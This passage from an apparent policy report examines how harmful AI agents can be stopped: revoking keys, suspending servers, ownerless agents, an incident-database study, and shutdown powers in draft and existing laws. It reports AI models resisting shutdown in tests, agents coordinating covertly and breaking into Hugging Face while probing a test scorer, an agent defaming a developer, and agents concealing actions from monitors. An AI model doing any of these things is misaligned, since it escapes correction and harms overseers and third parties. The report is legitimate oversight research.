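| Revoke credentials and payment methods | Operator, each service, the bank | Seconds to hours; longer if credit is prepaid | The program, and any access the operator overlooked | Other programs that share the login or card | A list of credentials, permissions and recent payments |
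| Cut off the hardware | Owner, data centre or electricity company | Immediately | Copies on other machines | Other users of the same equipment | A copy of the disk and memory |

These speeds apply only after whoever controls the stop point has decided to act. A company that receives a stranger's complaint may take days to decide.

The operator can usually stop the agent fastest and with the least disruption to others. The payroll consultant can end his agent's program in seconds, but he should also check whether anything will start it again. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent to set up cron jobs, commands that run automatically at set times, to check mentions on GitHub, find projects and submit code. If the computer runs such commands separately from the agent's program, ending the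 program doesn't delete them, and the agent may resume work at the next scheduled time.

An abrupt stop can also cause damage. If the agent stops after updating 70 of the 140 personnel records, the client may pay half its staff at the old rates. Perez compares this with a chemical plant, where workers shut down equipment in a set order because cutting the power suddenly could cause the release they want to prevent. Wrong pay is easier to correct than a data leak, so the consultant should stop the agent first and repair the records later. With an agent that controls payments or machinery, it may be safer to finish or reverse the current step before stopping.

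If the agent is still publishing, the consultant should first revoke the login it publishes with. This stops new posts but leaves the program running, so he can copy any records of recent activity that exist only in memory before he shuts the program down.

The model provider can stop an agent by canceling its access key, a long password that identifies the paying account whenever a program sends text to the model. The agent then gets no more answers from that model. If the consultant uses the same key for several clients, the work for all of them stops too, though this is still much narrower than withdrawing the model from every customer. The provider also has to work out which key to cancel, and it may not know whether the agent is halfway through a payment.

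Suspending the server stops the agent's program whichever model it uses. According to *Agents Unleashed*, OpenClaw can run on a local computer or on a virtual machine in the cloud, a simulated computer rented from a hosting company. Only the rented machine has an outside host. The host can usually pause it and make a snapshot, which copies its disk and sometimes its memory. A snapshot may be the most complete record anyone obtains, because it can capture the instructions, logs and installed software at one moment. The host should therefore pause the machine rather than delete it, even though this will also stop the consultant's other programs there.

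A platform can stop an agent from posting on its site, but the agent may open another account or post elsewhere. New accounts are easy to get. *Agents Unleashed* reports that OpenClaw users got over a million agents to open accounts on Moltbook, a social network for agents, within a week. Platforms should freeze accounts instead of deleting them, so that investigators can still examine them.

Revoking an agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it use other services, takes more work than closing one account. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, warned that an OpenClaw agent's configuration file contains every credential it uses (reported in Krebs on Security, 2026). The operator can use this file as a checklist, but if OpenClaw's control page has been left open to the internet, strangers may be able to read the file too. They could then impersonate the operator,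 take data through the agent's connections, and keep using copied credentials after the agent stopped. The operator should therefore revoke every credential in the file, even if the agent is already off, and store any copy of the file securely.

Revoking an agent's access may not stop it immediately. Some services issue temporary access tokens that remain valid until they expire, even after someone cancels the credential behind them. Similarly, cancelling a payment card prevents new purchases, but credit the operator has already bought remains available.

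Cutting off the hardware works whatever the software is doing, but only on that machine. Perez warns that a power cut can destroy or corrupt the logs that investigators need. In a data centre, it may also affect other customers. Researchers have proposed processors that would keep working only if the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed their authorisation. This could make it possible to stop an agent on a private computer, but it would not affect processors that people already own.

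When many agents work together, another place to intervene is the channel they use to communicate. In OpenAI's July 2026 test, about 1,200 agents that the company had meant to keep separate exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board they had organised. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Perez notes that their channel was a shared store of software components, which the agents were supposed to read but not change. Closing that channel would have made coordination harder, but each agent could have kept running.

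### Stopping an agent without its cooperation

Stopping an agent should not depend on its cooperation. Typing "stop" into its chat window relies on that cooperation, because the instruction is only one more piece of text for the model to process, and the model may not follow it. Some models have interfered with shutdown in controlled tests, though Perez cautions that these tests used artificial situations, that the models often suspected a test, and that nobody knows how common the behaviour is in ordinary use.

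Agents can also be too obedient. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The stranger gained control, and the deletion could have destroyed evidence. A stop command therefore needs a reliable check on who sent it, and the agent should not do that check itself.

The off-switch should act on the program, the server or the credentials, from an account the agent can't use. If the payroll agent's login can restart its own server, the consultant needs to remove that permission before relying on suspending the server. He should also keep the logs somewhere the agent can't change them. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) found that outsiders could halt agents by placing a signal in the agents' surroundings, but the experiments used safety-trained models, so this method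 still depends on how the model responds.

A person may also be too slow to stop an agent. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged most violations three or four steps before they happened. If an agent takes a step every ten seconds, that gives 30 to 40 seconds' warning, and a consultant who is asleep couldn't respond in time. A separate program could suspend the agent's publishing login within that time, and the consultant could decide in the morning whether to restore it. False alarms would interrupt harmless work, so this safeguard makes most sense for actions that are hard to reverse, such as posting a file publicly.

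### Several model providers and open-weight models

Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, which made the agent harder to stop as well as harder to trace. If one provider had cancelled the agent's key, the operator could have switched to another company's model. Every provider would have had to act to stop the agent, but each saw only part of its work, and that part might not have justified cancelling the key.

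An agent that uses several model providers can still be stopped in other places. Rathbun ran on one virtual machine, so suspending that machine would have stopped it whichever model it was using. But if the virtual machine was on the operator's own computer, no outside host could have suspended it. GitHub was probably the most useful place for an outsider to intervene, because Rathbun submitted its code and published its articles there. Closing its GitHub account would have ended most of its public activity, but the agent itself would have kept running.

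Operators who run an open-weight model themselves have no model provider that can cut off their agent. Some operators instead pay a company to run the model for them, and that company can cancel their API key as any other provider can. Others put the model on a rented server, which the host can suspend. An operator who runs both the model and the agent's program on a home computer needs neither company.

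| Set-up | Can a model provider stop it? | Can a host stop it? | What else outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One commercial model, rented server | Yes | Yes | Close accounts, block payments |
| Several commercial models, rented server | Only if all of them act | Yes | Close accounts, block payments |
| Open-weight model on a rented server | No | Yes | Close accounts, block payments |
| Open-weight model on the operator's own computer | No | No | Close accounts, cut the internet connection, seize the computer |

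*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor models in use, verify facts about them, or enforce rules on them. Large commercial providers already use the technology behind fifteen of these, though it isn't always reliable enough for a regulator. This suggests that most of the basic tools for controlling commercial models exist. But the assessment relies on evidence from commercial providers, and Ansari notes that platform-run controls are less effective when people run open-weight models locally. Users can also retrain a model to defeat its built-in safeguards, while controls outside the model may still work.

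For an agent on private hardware, most of the remaining controls are outside both the model and the machine. An internet provider can disconnect the operator's home, but this cuts off everyone who lives there, and the operator may switch to a mobile connection. Officials can seize the computer if they know where it is. Websites can close the agent's accounts, and possible victims can block it from their own systems, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. Seizing the computer stops the agent itself, while the other measures only limit what it can reach.

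### Agents with no owner

An ownerless agent has no operator to shut it down, but it still needs a model, a computer and usually some money. Suppose an operator dies and leaves an agent running on a rented server with $300 of prepaid credit. If the server and a commercial model together cost $2 a day, the agent can run for 150 days. The server host or the model provider could stop it much sooner. Before deleting anything, the host should save a snapshot of the server, because it may have the only copy of the agent's logs and instructions.

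An agent that earns its own income, like the hypothetical one in the argument for legal personhood, would not run out of money in this way. It would still need a host willing to accept payment, but if one host suspended it, a copy could already be running on a server in another country.

An ownerless agent would be hardest to stop if it used an open-weight model on a computer whose owner didn't know it was there. Neither the model's developer nor a hosting company could switch the agent off. Investigators would have to trace the computer through the agent's network traffic and ask the owner to disconnect it. Meanwhile, platforms and likely victims would have to keep the agent out of their systems. If the agent had copies on many such computers, investigators would have to find every copy.

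Containing the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in November 2008, took similar cooperation. Perez recounts that antivirus companies, domain-name organisations and internet service providers worked together against it. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". An agent may be harder to contain than a worm, because a worm follows fixed code and an agent could change its methods.

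Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* argues that self-sovereign AI agents, which sustain themselves without an owner, are inevitable and that banning open-source models or passing other regulation won't solve the problem. It suggests that people may want more open-weight models to defend themselves. Rules may be unable to prevent every such agent from starting, but rules and company policies can make one harder to keep running, since many of the computers and services it would need belong to companies that can refuse to serve it. Defensive models could help detect an agent, though somebody would still have to disconnect it.

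### How often harmful AI systems are stopped

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to study what happens in practice. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents by whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and whether anything could have stopped it. The classifications were based on the database's summary and up to eight reports for each incident. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

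In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, private organisations such as developers stopped it 76 times, government bodies 58 times, courts 41 times, and platforms or cloud companies 34 times. Automatic cut-offs built into the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped it 32 times.

The 80% figure depends on the study's definition of a stop, which includes only interruptions while the harm is happening. In 2016, for example, a security robot collided with a small child in a shopping mall and then continued its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the study counts the incident as having no stop. The payroll leak might also count as having no stop if the consultant switched off his agent the next morning, after its only improper upload.

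In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 and technical capacity in 126. The study classed no incident as impossible to stop even in principle.

The boundary between an unused stop and a missing one is unclear. Perez gives the example of an operator who can switch off a system but has no legal duty to do so. Rathbun's operator may have been in this position during the six days the agent kept running after the attack. One coder could say that a stop was available, and another that nobody had the authority to require its use. Claude and Codex disagreed about this boundary in 273 of the 972 incidents.

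Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in 91% of incidents on whether AI was central, in 80% on what had stopped the system, and in 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Adjusted for chance agreement, their scores were 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. These scores can look low when most cases fall into one category, as they did here, but the feasibility findings are clearly less secure than the finding that few incidents involved a stop. Perez also checked 24 cases on which both models agreed, most of them difficult, and changed the coding in five.

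Perez settled many of the remaining disagreements under rules fixed in advance, which usually favoured the answer less helpful to the study's argument. Resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise the share of incidents without a stop to about 86%. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, the share was 82.6%. The finding that most recorded incidents had no stop is therefore fairly robust. It doesn't show how often people stop harmful AI in general, because harms that people quietly prevent are unlikely to appear in the database.

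### What the study implies for leaks by agents

The missing element varied by type of harm and type of system. The table covers some of the 632 incidents in which a stop was possible but absent, and some incidents appear in more than one row.

| Incidents | Missing legal authority | Missing technical capacity | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational harm, all systems | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm, all systems | 13 | 51 | 20% |
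| Agentic systems, all harms | 5 | 30 | 14% |
| Agentic systems, physical harm | 2 | 22 | 8% |
| Agentic systems, other harms | 3 | 8 | 27% |

An agent that leaks a personnel file belongs in both the first row (informational harms) and the third (agentic systems). The first row suggests that somebody could have stopped the agent but lacked the authority, while the third suggests that nobody had the technical means to stop it.

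The figures for agentic systems provide little evidence about leaks. Of the 30 cases in which technical capacity was missing, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. Excluding physical harm leaves 11 cases in the whole group, and those may include financial and other harms as well as leaks. If three of the eight technical cases had been coded as legal instead, the majority would have switched. Perez did not plan this breakdown in advance and describes it as exploratory.

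The figures for informational harm have a different weakness, which is that they are more informative about removing material than about stopping an agent. Under the study's rules, coders had to treat harm from AI-generated material spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Perez reasoned that the main things missing were a duty to take the material down and a way to enforce that duty across borders. The rule also had a large effect on the overall result. Both models cited it in 249 of the 506 legal cases. On the extreme assumption that all 249 were technical, the legal share of the 632 incidents would fall from 80% to 41%.

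The study therefore can't show which element is usually missing when an agent leaks information. The agent's set-up is a better guide. If the payroll agent uses a commercial model and a rented server, the provider and the host can already stop it, but there may be no one with the authority to make them act. If the consultant runs an open-weight model on his own computer, an order to the provider or the host would achieve nothing, so it would have to go to him or to officials who could find and seize the machine.

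## Who should have the power to order a shutdown

If the payroll agent runs on a rented server, the host can suspend it in minutes, but the 140 employees may have no way to make the host do so. A law could give the employees, a regulator or a minister the power to order a suspension. Whoever held that power could misuse it to silence an agent that had done nothing wrong, or to cut off thousands of people with no connection to the leak. The choice therefore depends on what each candidate knows and wants, and on how fast each can act.

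### Four questions about any stop

Perez argues that a "kill switch" is a legal arrangement as well as a device. Its designers have to decide what it can stop, who may use it and on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts when people make or challenge a decision to use it.

The rules for stopping an escalator are simple. Anyone may press the red button, and nobody needs training to recognise a person in trouble. Yet in February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The campaign may not explain the whole difference, but people can use the power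 to order a shutdown only if they know they have it.

It is harder to decide who should be able to shut down the payroll agent, because different parties control the points where it can be stopped. The employees who know that the file is private don't know which computer runs the agent, and the host that does know can't tell whether the file is private.

California dealt with a similar split in oil refineries after a fire at a Chevron refinery in 2012. The state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A comparable rule for agents would let the employees raise an alarm that the host would have to answer, without letting any stranger switch off a customer's server.

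### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Speed | Knowledge | Conflict of interest | Risk of abuse | Means of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Seconds, if awake and willing | The task, permissions and logs | Wants the work finished, and may want to hide a mistake | Low, unless the agent has exposed the operator | Outsiders have none if the operator refuses to act |
| Model provider, host or platform | Minutes, once it decides | Its own part of the agent's activity | Loses a customer if it acts, risks blame if it doesn't | Moderate, because it may give in to pressure | Usually its own complaints process, or a contract claim |
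| Harmed person, through a court | Days, sometimes hours | The harm, but rarely the agent's set-up | The claimant has one, but the judge should not | Moderate if nobody argues the other side | A higher court |
| Regulator | Hours if well prepared, otherwise weeks | Technical staff, who depend on companies' records | May want to protect its reputation or its industry | Moderate | The regulator, then a court |
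| Government emergency power | Hours | Possibly secret intelligence | Severe if the agent has exposed the government | High | Often only after the stop |

The operator should have the main duty to stop a harmful agent, because they can do so quickly and with the least disruption. Such a duty would have made it unlawful for MJ Rathbun's operator to leave the agent running for days after learning of the attack on Scott Shambaugh. But an operator may switch off an agent because it has reported the operator's misconduct. People should be free to turn off their own software, so the law should require operators to keep the logs rather than keep the agent running.

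Model providers and hosts can act when the operator won't, though few have promised to. Perez examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found commitments to delay development or withhold a release, but no provision for halting a model already in use. A victim therefore has no published procedure to use. A host could reasonably suspend an account for a short time on plausible evidence, because this does little lasting damage if the complaint is false. It should ask complainants for their names, because a business could otherwise disable a rival's agent with an anonymous complaint.

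A court is the most neutral candidate, but a judge needs time and usually needs to hear from both sides. When nobody appeared for WikiLeaks, a judge approved an order that made its whole site unreachable at its main address. Courts are therefore better suited to reviewing or extending a stop than to ordering the first one at short notice.

Regulators can be fast in fields they know well. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, European regulators on 12 March, and the US Federal Aviation Administration on 13 March, before anyone had established the cause. Other American regulators have less power. A workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, because only a court can do that, at the Secretary of Labor's request. The environmental regulator can issue its own emergency order, lasting up to sixty days, when a lawsuit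 would take too long. The environmental rule is the better model for AI agents because it allows a quick stop and limits how long it lasts, though sixty days would be far too long for most leaks.

These differences suggest that who can order a shutdown should depend on how long it lasts. The operator would have to stop an agent that was causing harm, and a provider or host could suspend it for a day or two. A regulator or court would have to approve anything longer. The government could use its emergency power only for serious harm likely to occur before a court could act, so the power would not be needed for the payroll leak.

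### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The US government ordered an emergency stop without such a division in June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with filters that sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards removed, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use it.

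*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026), reports that Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June ordering it to suspend access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic employees who were foreign nationals. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

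The government cited national security. According to Anthropic's account in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the order was prompted by the government learning of a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that let people use the model to find software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. Perez notes that the government did not publish the directive, state its legal basis or disclose a specific national-security finding.

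Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process "grounded in technical facts". The company had an obvious commercial interest in getting its models back, but its objection to the process was consistent with its earlier position. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing of models by qualified outsiders.

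The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June. Anthropic trained a filter to block the bypass, and the government checked that it worked. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

Rozenshtein considers the government's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Transformer's opinion article *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticises the administration for choosing export control, the "least answerable instrument it had". That criticism holds even if the bypass was dangerous. Anthropic and the government disagreed about technical facts, and no independent body was required to examine them before the models went offline or soon afterwards. The order was also too broad for its stated purpose, because it was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans.

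The restoration was better designed than the stop. Although no law required these steps, the public could regain access only after a particular fault had been repaired and someone outside the company had checked the repair.

### What forty AI laws and policies provide

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements to stop something in only seven.

| Law | Who must stop, or may order a stop | When |
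|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The deployer must suspend its use; authorities can order withdrawal or recall | Mainly for risks to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| California's AI Transparency Act | The provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of finding out | The customer has disabled the system's ability to label AI content |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | The provider must stop generating the content; regulators can suspend the service | Illegal content; refusal to correct it, or serious circumstances |
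| China's human-like AI measures (2026) | The provider must limit or stop the service; regulators can order it stopped | A major security threat; refusal to correct a violation |
| South Korea's informatization act | The head of any central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| South Korea's AI act (2026) | The science minister can order a company to end a violation | After an investigation finds one |
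| Vietnam's AI law | Companies must fix, suspend or recall the system; state agencies can require suspension or recall | A serious incident |

The proportion is less informative than it sounds. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which mostly resemble one another. Counting them as one entry would make the proportion seven out of 28. The forty also include voluntary standards and company policies, which can't contain binding law. They leave out general powers such as export controls and court injunctions.

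The gaps in the seven laws matter more. Only the EU act, the older South Korean act and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping an AI system while it is running. The other four deal with a service, a licence or a violation. None of the seven requires anyone to stop the servers on which an agent runs, and none specifies who may authorise a restart or on what evidence.

Few of these shutdown powers would help the payroll employees even if they applied everywhere. South Korea's emergency shutdown requires a threat to life or body. Leaked salaries do not pose one, although a leaked home address might if an employee was hiding from a violent former partner. China's 2023 measures would cover more leaks because they apply to illegal content in general. But that also leaves the power open to abuse, because a government can define illegal content to include embarrassing documents.

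### The stop provisions in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that the person overseeing one can halt it "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The Act uses "provider" to mean the company that supplies the complete system. Perez points out that the Act does not define a safe state or give any public authority the power to press the button. For the payroll agent, a safe state would presumably mean no half-finished records, no scheduled restart and no working login to a public site.

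Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act requires deployers, who are roughly the operators, to monitor high-risk systems. If they have reason to think that using a system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend their use of it and promptly tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. The duty depends on the provider, who writes the instructions, and the deployer, who judges the risk, and both may prefer to keep the system running.

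Neither article applies yet. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU has postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as education and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Anyone dealing with a leak before the relevant date will have to rely on other law.

Whether a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk is also unsettled. The classification depends partly on the provider's intended use, and a general-purpose agent has many possible uses. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the provider clearly excluded high-risk uses in all its materials, including its instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the rest of the materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.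 Under this reading, a company that advertised its agent for "any office task", including choosing job applicants, would have to provide the stop button.

Operators could take on the provider's duties by accident. Under Article 25, someone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. If the payroll consultant started using a general office agent to rank his client's job applicants, he might have to supply a stop procedure for a system built on a model that another company runs. The original provider would have to help him comply, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. A hobbyist like Rathbun's operator might have no duties, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

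The public powers in the Act are too slow or too broad for a leak. National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system, but may give it up to 15 working days to comply. The Commission can require a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model, but doing so to stop one agent would affect every customer.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would let the U.S. Secretary of Homeland Security order AI companies to limit or shut down their systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It has not become law.

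The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company is covered only if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would update these definitions within 90 days of the law's passage and every year after that.

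Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down completely. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. Any of these events would qualify, provided it happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
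- Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires a minimum amount of harm. A trivial act of concealment could therefore allow the government to order a shutdown, although the order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

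Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident had occurred. The company would then have to preserve the model's files and activity records, notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would check compliance and report its reasons to Congress.

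A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and the law would treat silence as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order, but the court would have no deadline for deciding.

After notice and a hearing, the government could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the general requirements, and up to $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders. A company that defied an emergency order for the first week could owe $140 million. Few companies would take that risk, so most orders would take effect whether or not they were justified.

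Perez identifies several gaps in the bill. It sets no time limit for an order and no conditions for lifting it. It applies to the company that operates the technology, but not to the hosts whose servers run the agents. It also requires that an incident has already happened, so the Secretary could not act on strong evidence that one was imminent.

### Whether the bill would reach known cases

The payroll consultant is far below the revenue threshold and offers no AI service to anyone else, so Homeland Security could not order him to do anything. It might be able to give an order to the company whose model he uses, but only if the leak counted as a covered incident. The leak killed nobody and cost far less than $100 million. Calling it a loss of control would also stretch the definition, because the agent was trying to save a file as he had asked, although it chose a terrible place to save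 it.

The required technical abilities would be more useful than the emergency power. A covered provider would have to be able to suspend an account that risked breaking the law or the provider's own terms, a much lower standard than the one for the emergency power. The employees would still have no right to make the provider use that ability. If the consultant ran an open-weight model on his own computer, no covered company would be involved in running the agent.

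The bill also might not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which its sponsors use to justify it. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to the break-in and to the June order against Anthropic. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and the bill excludes incidents in structured testing. The version that Lieu's office posted is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, so the drafters may not have had such a case in mind.

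A court could read the exclusion narrowly. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have broken into another company's computers have left that environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, so OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a structured test.

Without the exclusion, the break-in might well count as a loss of control. Perez cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research that found the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, a goal OpenAI presumably did not intend. But one of the models involved was unreleased, so OpenAI could also argue that it was neither offering the model to customers nor earning revenue from it, as the definition of a covered company seems to require. Congress could fix most of these problems by ending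 the testing exclusion as soon as a system acts on computers outside the test, and by covering unreleased models that large companies run.

The June order did not meet the bill's conditions either. Researchers had shown that people could get round Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody had reported deaths, large losses or a system out of control, so the Secretary could not have ordered a shutdown under the bill as written. The sponsors may regard this as a useful limit, but it means the bill does not replace the export-control power that the government used. A future administration could still use that power to avoid the bill's conditions.

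### Perez's proposed reform

Perez proposes a two-layer reform. The first layer is meant to ensure that somebody can stop a dangerous system. Everyone who controls a stop point would have to stay able to use it, and the companies involved would need a joint plan before the agent started work. The agency that oversees the system could order cloud companies and other infrastructure providers to interrupt a particular agent when necessary to prevent serious, imminent harm. Each order would have to give reasons and state what would allow the agent to restart, and it would expire after a short period unless the agency produced new evidence. Anyone affected could get a prompt review.

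This layer would also give more weight to evidence from people other than the developer. AI developers design most of the tests of their own models and interpret the results, although they have a financial interest in keeping the models available. Perez wants regulators and independent evaluators to have an enforceable right to inspect the evidence. If a deployer submitted credible evidence, the regulator would have to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. It could be useful to give people harmed by a leak the same right to require an investigation, since they are often the first to notice the leak.

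The second layer is designed on the assumption that some stops will fail. It includes manual controls on physical equipment, backup arrangements for essential services, and records that the agent can't alter. It would also delay certain actions that are hard to reverse. For leaks, such a delay may be more useful than any shutdown power. If the code-sharing site had held the payroll agent's first public upload until eight in the morning, the consultant could have cancelled it before anyone saw the file. Delaying most files would do little harm, but delaying urgent news or safety warnings would do much more, so people would need a way to approve those immediately.

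The proposal would place a heavy burden on small operators if it applied in full to every agent. A consultant can reasonably keep a list of his agent's logins and know how to suspend its server, but he can't negotiate a shutdown plan with a cloud company. Standard plans written by the hosts would be more realistic for customers like him.

### When the agent exposes the government

Suppose a water ministry uses an agent to file test results, and the agent publishes records showing that officials hid contamination. The ministry orders the model provider to suspend the agent, citing a threat to critical infrastructure. The provider has nothing to gain from contesting the order and complies within the hour. The public never sees the remaining records, and if the ministry controls the server, it can delete them.

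The AI Kill Switch Act might allow the first part of this in the United States. One of its examples of loss of control is a system that disobeys its operator in a matter relating to critical infrastructure, which describes the agent well. The example would apply even though the records were true and publishing them had harmed nobody. The Department of Homeland Security would decide whether an incident had occurred and would also hear the first appeal. Only the company that received the order could appeal, so the residents who drink the water could not. The company would at least have to preserve the activity records, but any it submitted to the department would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

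Stopping the agent could still be right, because an agent that publishes files without permission may release residents' medical complaints next. The danger is that the stop becomes a reason to suppress the records as well. An order to suspend the agent should leave online what it has already published, and any request to remove that material should follow the ordinary removal rules. If the government's real reason for a stop is to keep the agent from publishing something, a court should treat the order like any other attempt to block publication in advance.

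The evidence for a shutdown should concern what the agent did, such as using a login it had no right to use or sending out people's personal data, and not whether it embarrassed the government. An official should have to swear to the facts, and a technical expert from outside the official's agency should confirm them from the logs. If some of the evidence is secret, a judge can examine it in private, with a security-cleared lawyer arguing against the government. An agency whose own conduct appears in the documents should have to ask a court for the order instead of issuing it.

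A first emergency order could last 72 hours, which is long enough to copy the logs and find a judge. That might be too long if the records came out two days before an election, so a court should be able to hear an urgent challenge the same day. After 72 hours, the order should lapse unless a judge extends it. The AI Kill Switch Act does the opposite, keeping a shutdown in place if the government says nothing. American courts already limit most emergency orders made without hearing the other side to 14 days, with one extension for good cause, and the same limit would suit orders to shut down an agent.

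The operator, the provider and members of the public who want the information should be able to challenge a shutdown order. They also need protection against repeated orders. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the ban as too broad, and the government withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court later found that the second ban had not breached the first court's order. A new order to shut down an agent should require new evidence. Otherwise, a government that lost in court could keep the agent offline by issuing one order after another.

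Nearly all of these rules apply after the agent has stopped, so they would not delay a response to a real emergency. The exception is the rule that an agency must go to court when its own conduct is at issue, but the host could still suspend the agent on its own judgement during that short delay. The rules would not help in a country whose courts won't rule against the government, and publishers there would have to rely on copies held abroad.

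### Conditions for restarting an agent

An order to stop should state what has to change before the agent can run again. The Federal Aviation Administration's order grounding the 737 MAX set no end date. When the agency lifted it in November 2020, it required specific corrections to each aircraft before its next flight. An open-ended order was sensible for an aircraft that might crash, but one against an agent that publishes information could become permanent censorship.

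The conditions for returning the payroll agent to work could be simple. The consultant would remove its access to public sites, cancel any scheduled commands that might repeat the upload, and test it on invented personnel records with the upload deliberately blocked. If it stopped and asked for help in each of, say, twenty trials, the client could let it return to real files, at first with a person approving every transfer. Its access to public sites should stay blocked, because twenty successful trials would not prove that the agent was safe. The client should decide whether the repair is good enough, because the consultant wants to get back to work and another leak would expose the client's data.

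The water ministry's agent needs different conditions, because the ministry could demand a "repair" that merely stops the agent from reporting contamination. An independent inspector should have to approve any change to what the agent may report and to whom. The ministry should be free to retire the agent once the inspector has a full copy of the records.

An agent with no owner should not restart when a shutdown order expires, since nobody would be there to repair it or stop it again. The host should keep it suspended until an identifiable person accepts responsibility for it. If the agent has published evidence of wrongdoing, a court can give its unpublished files to a regulator or journalist while it stays off.

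## What proposed rules for agents would change in three cases

A rule that keeps an ownerless agent shut down until somebody accepts responsibility for it combines accountability with a power to stop the agent. Several proposals from 2026 try to combine the two before anything goes wrong. Some set rules for agents and the people who run them, while three bills in the US Congress mostly regulate the companies that train the most advanced models. These two approaches would affect a leak very differently.

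### Rules for agents and their operators

Under the "authorized agency" scheme of March 2026, an agent works within set limits on its authority, a named human is responsible for it, its owner has the right to interrupt it, and a traceable chain of authorisation connects its actions to the people who allowed them. In the payroll case, a signed delegation would set the limits and link the agent to the consultant. A full chain would also include the client's decision to let him use its files.

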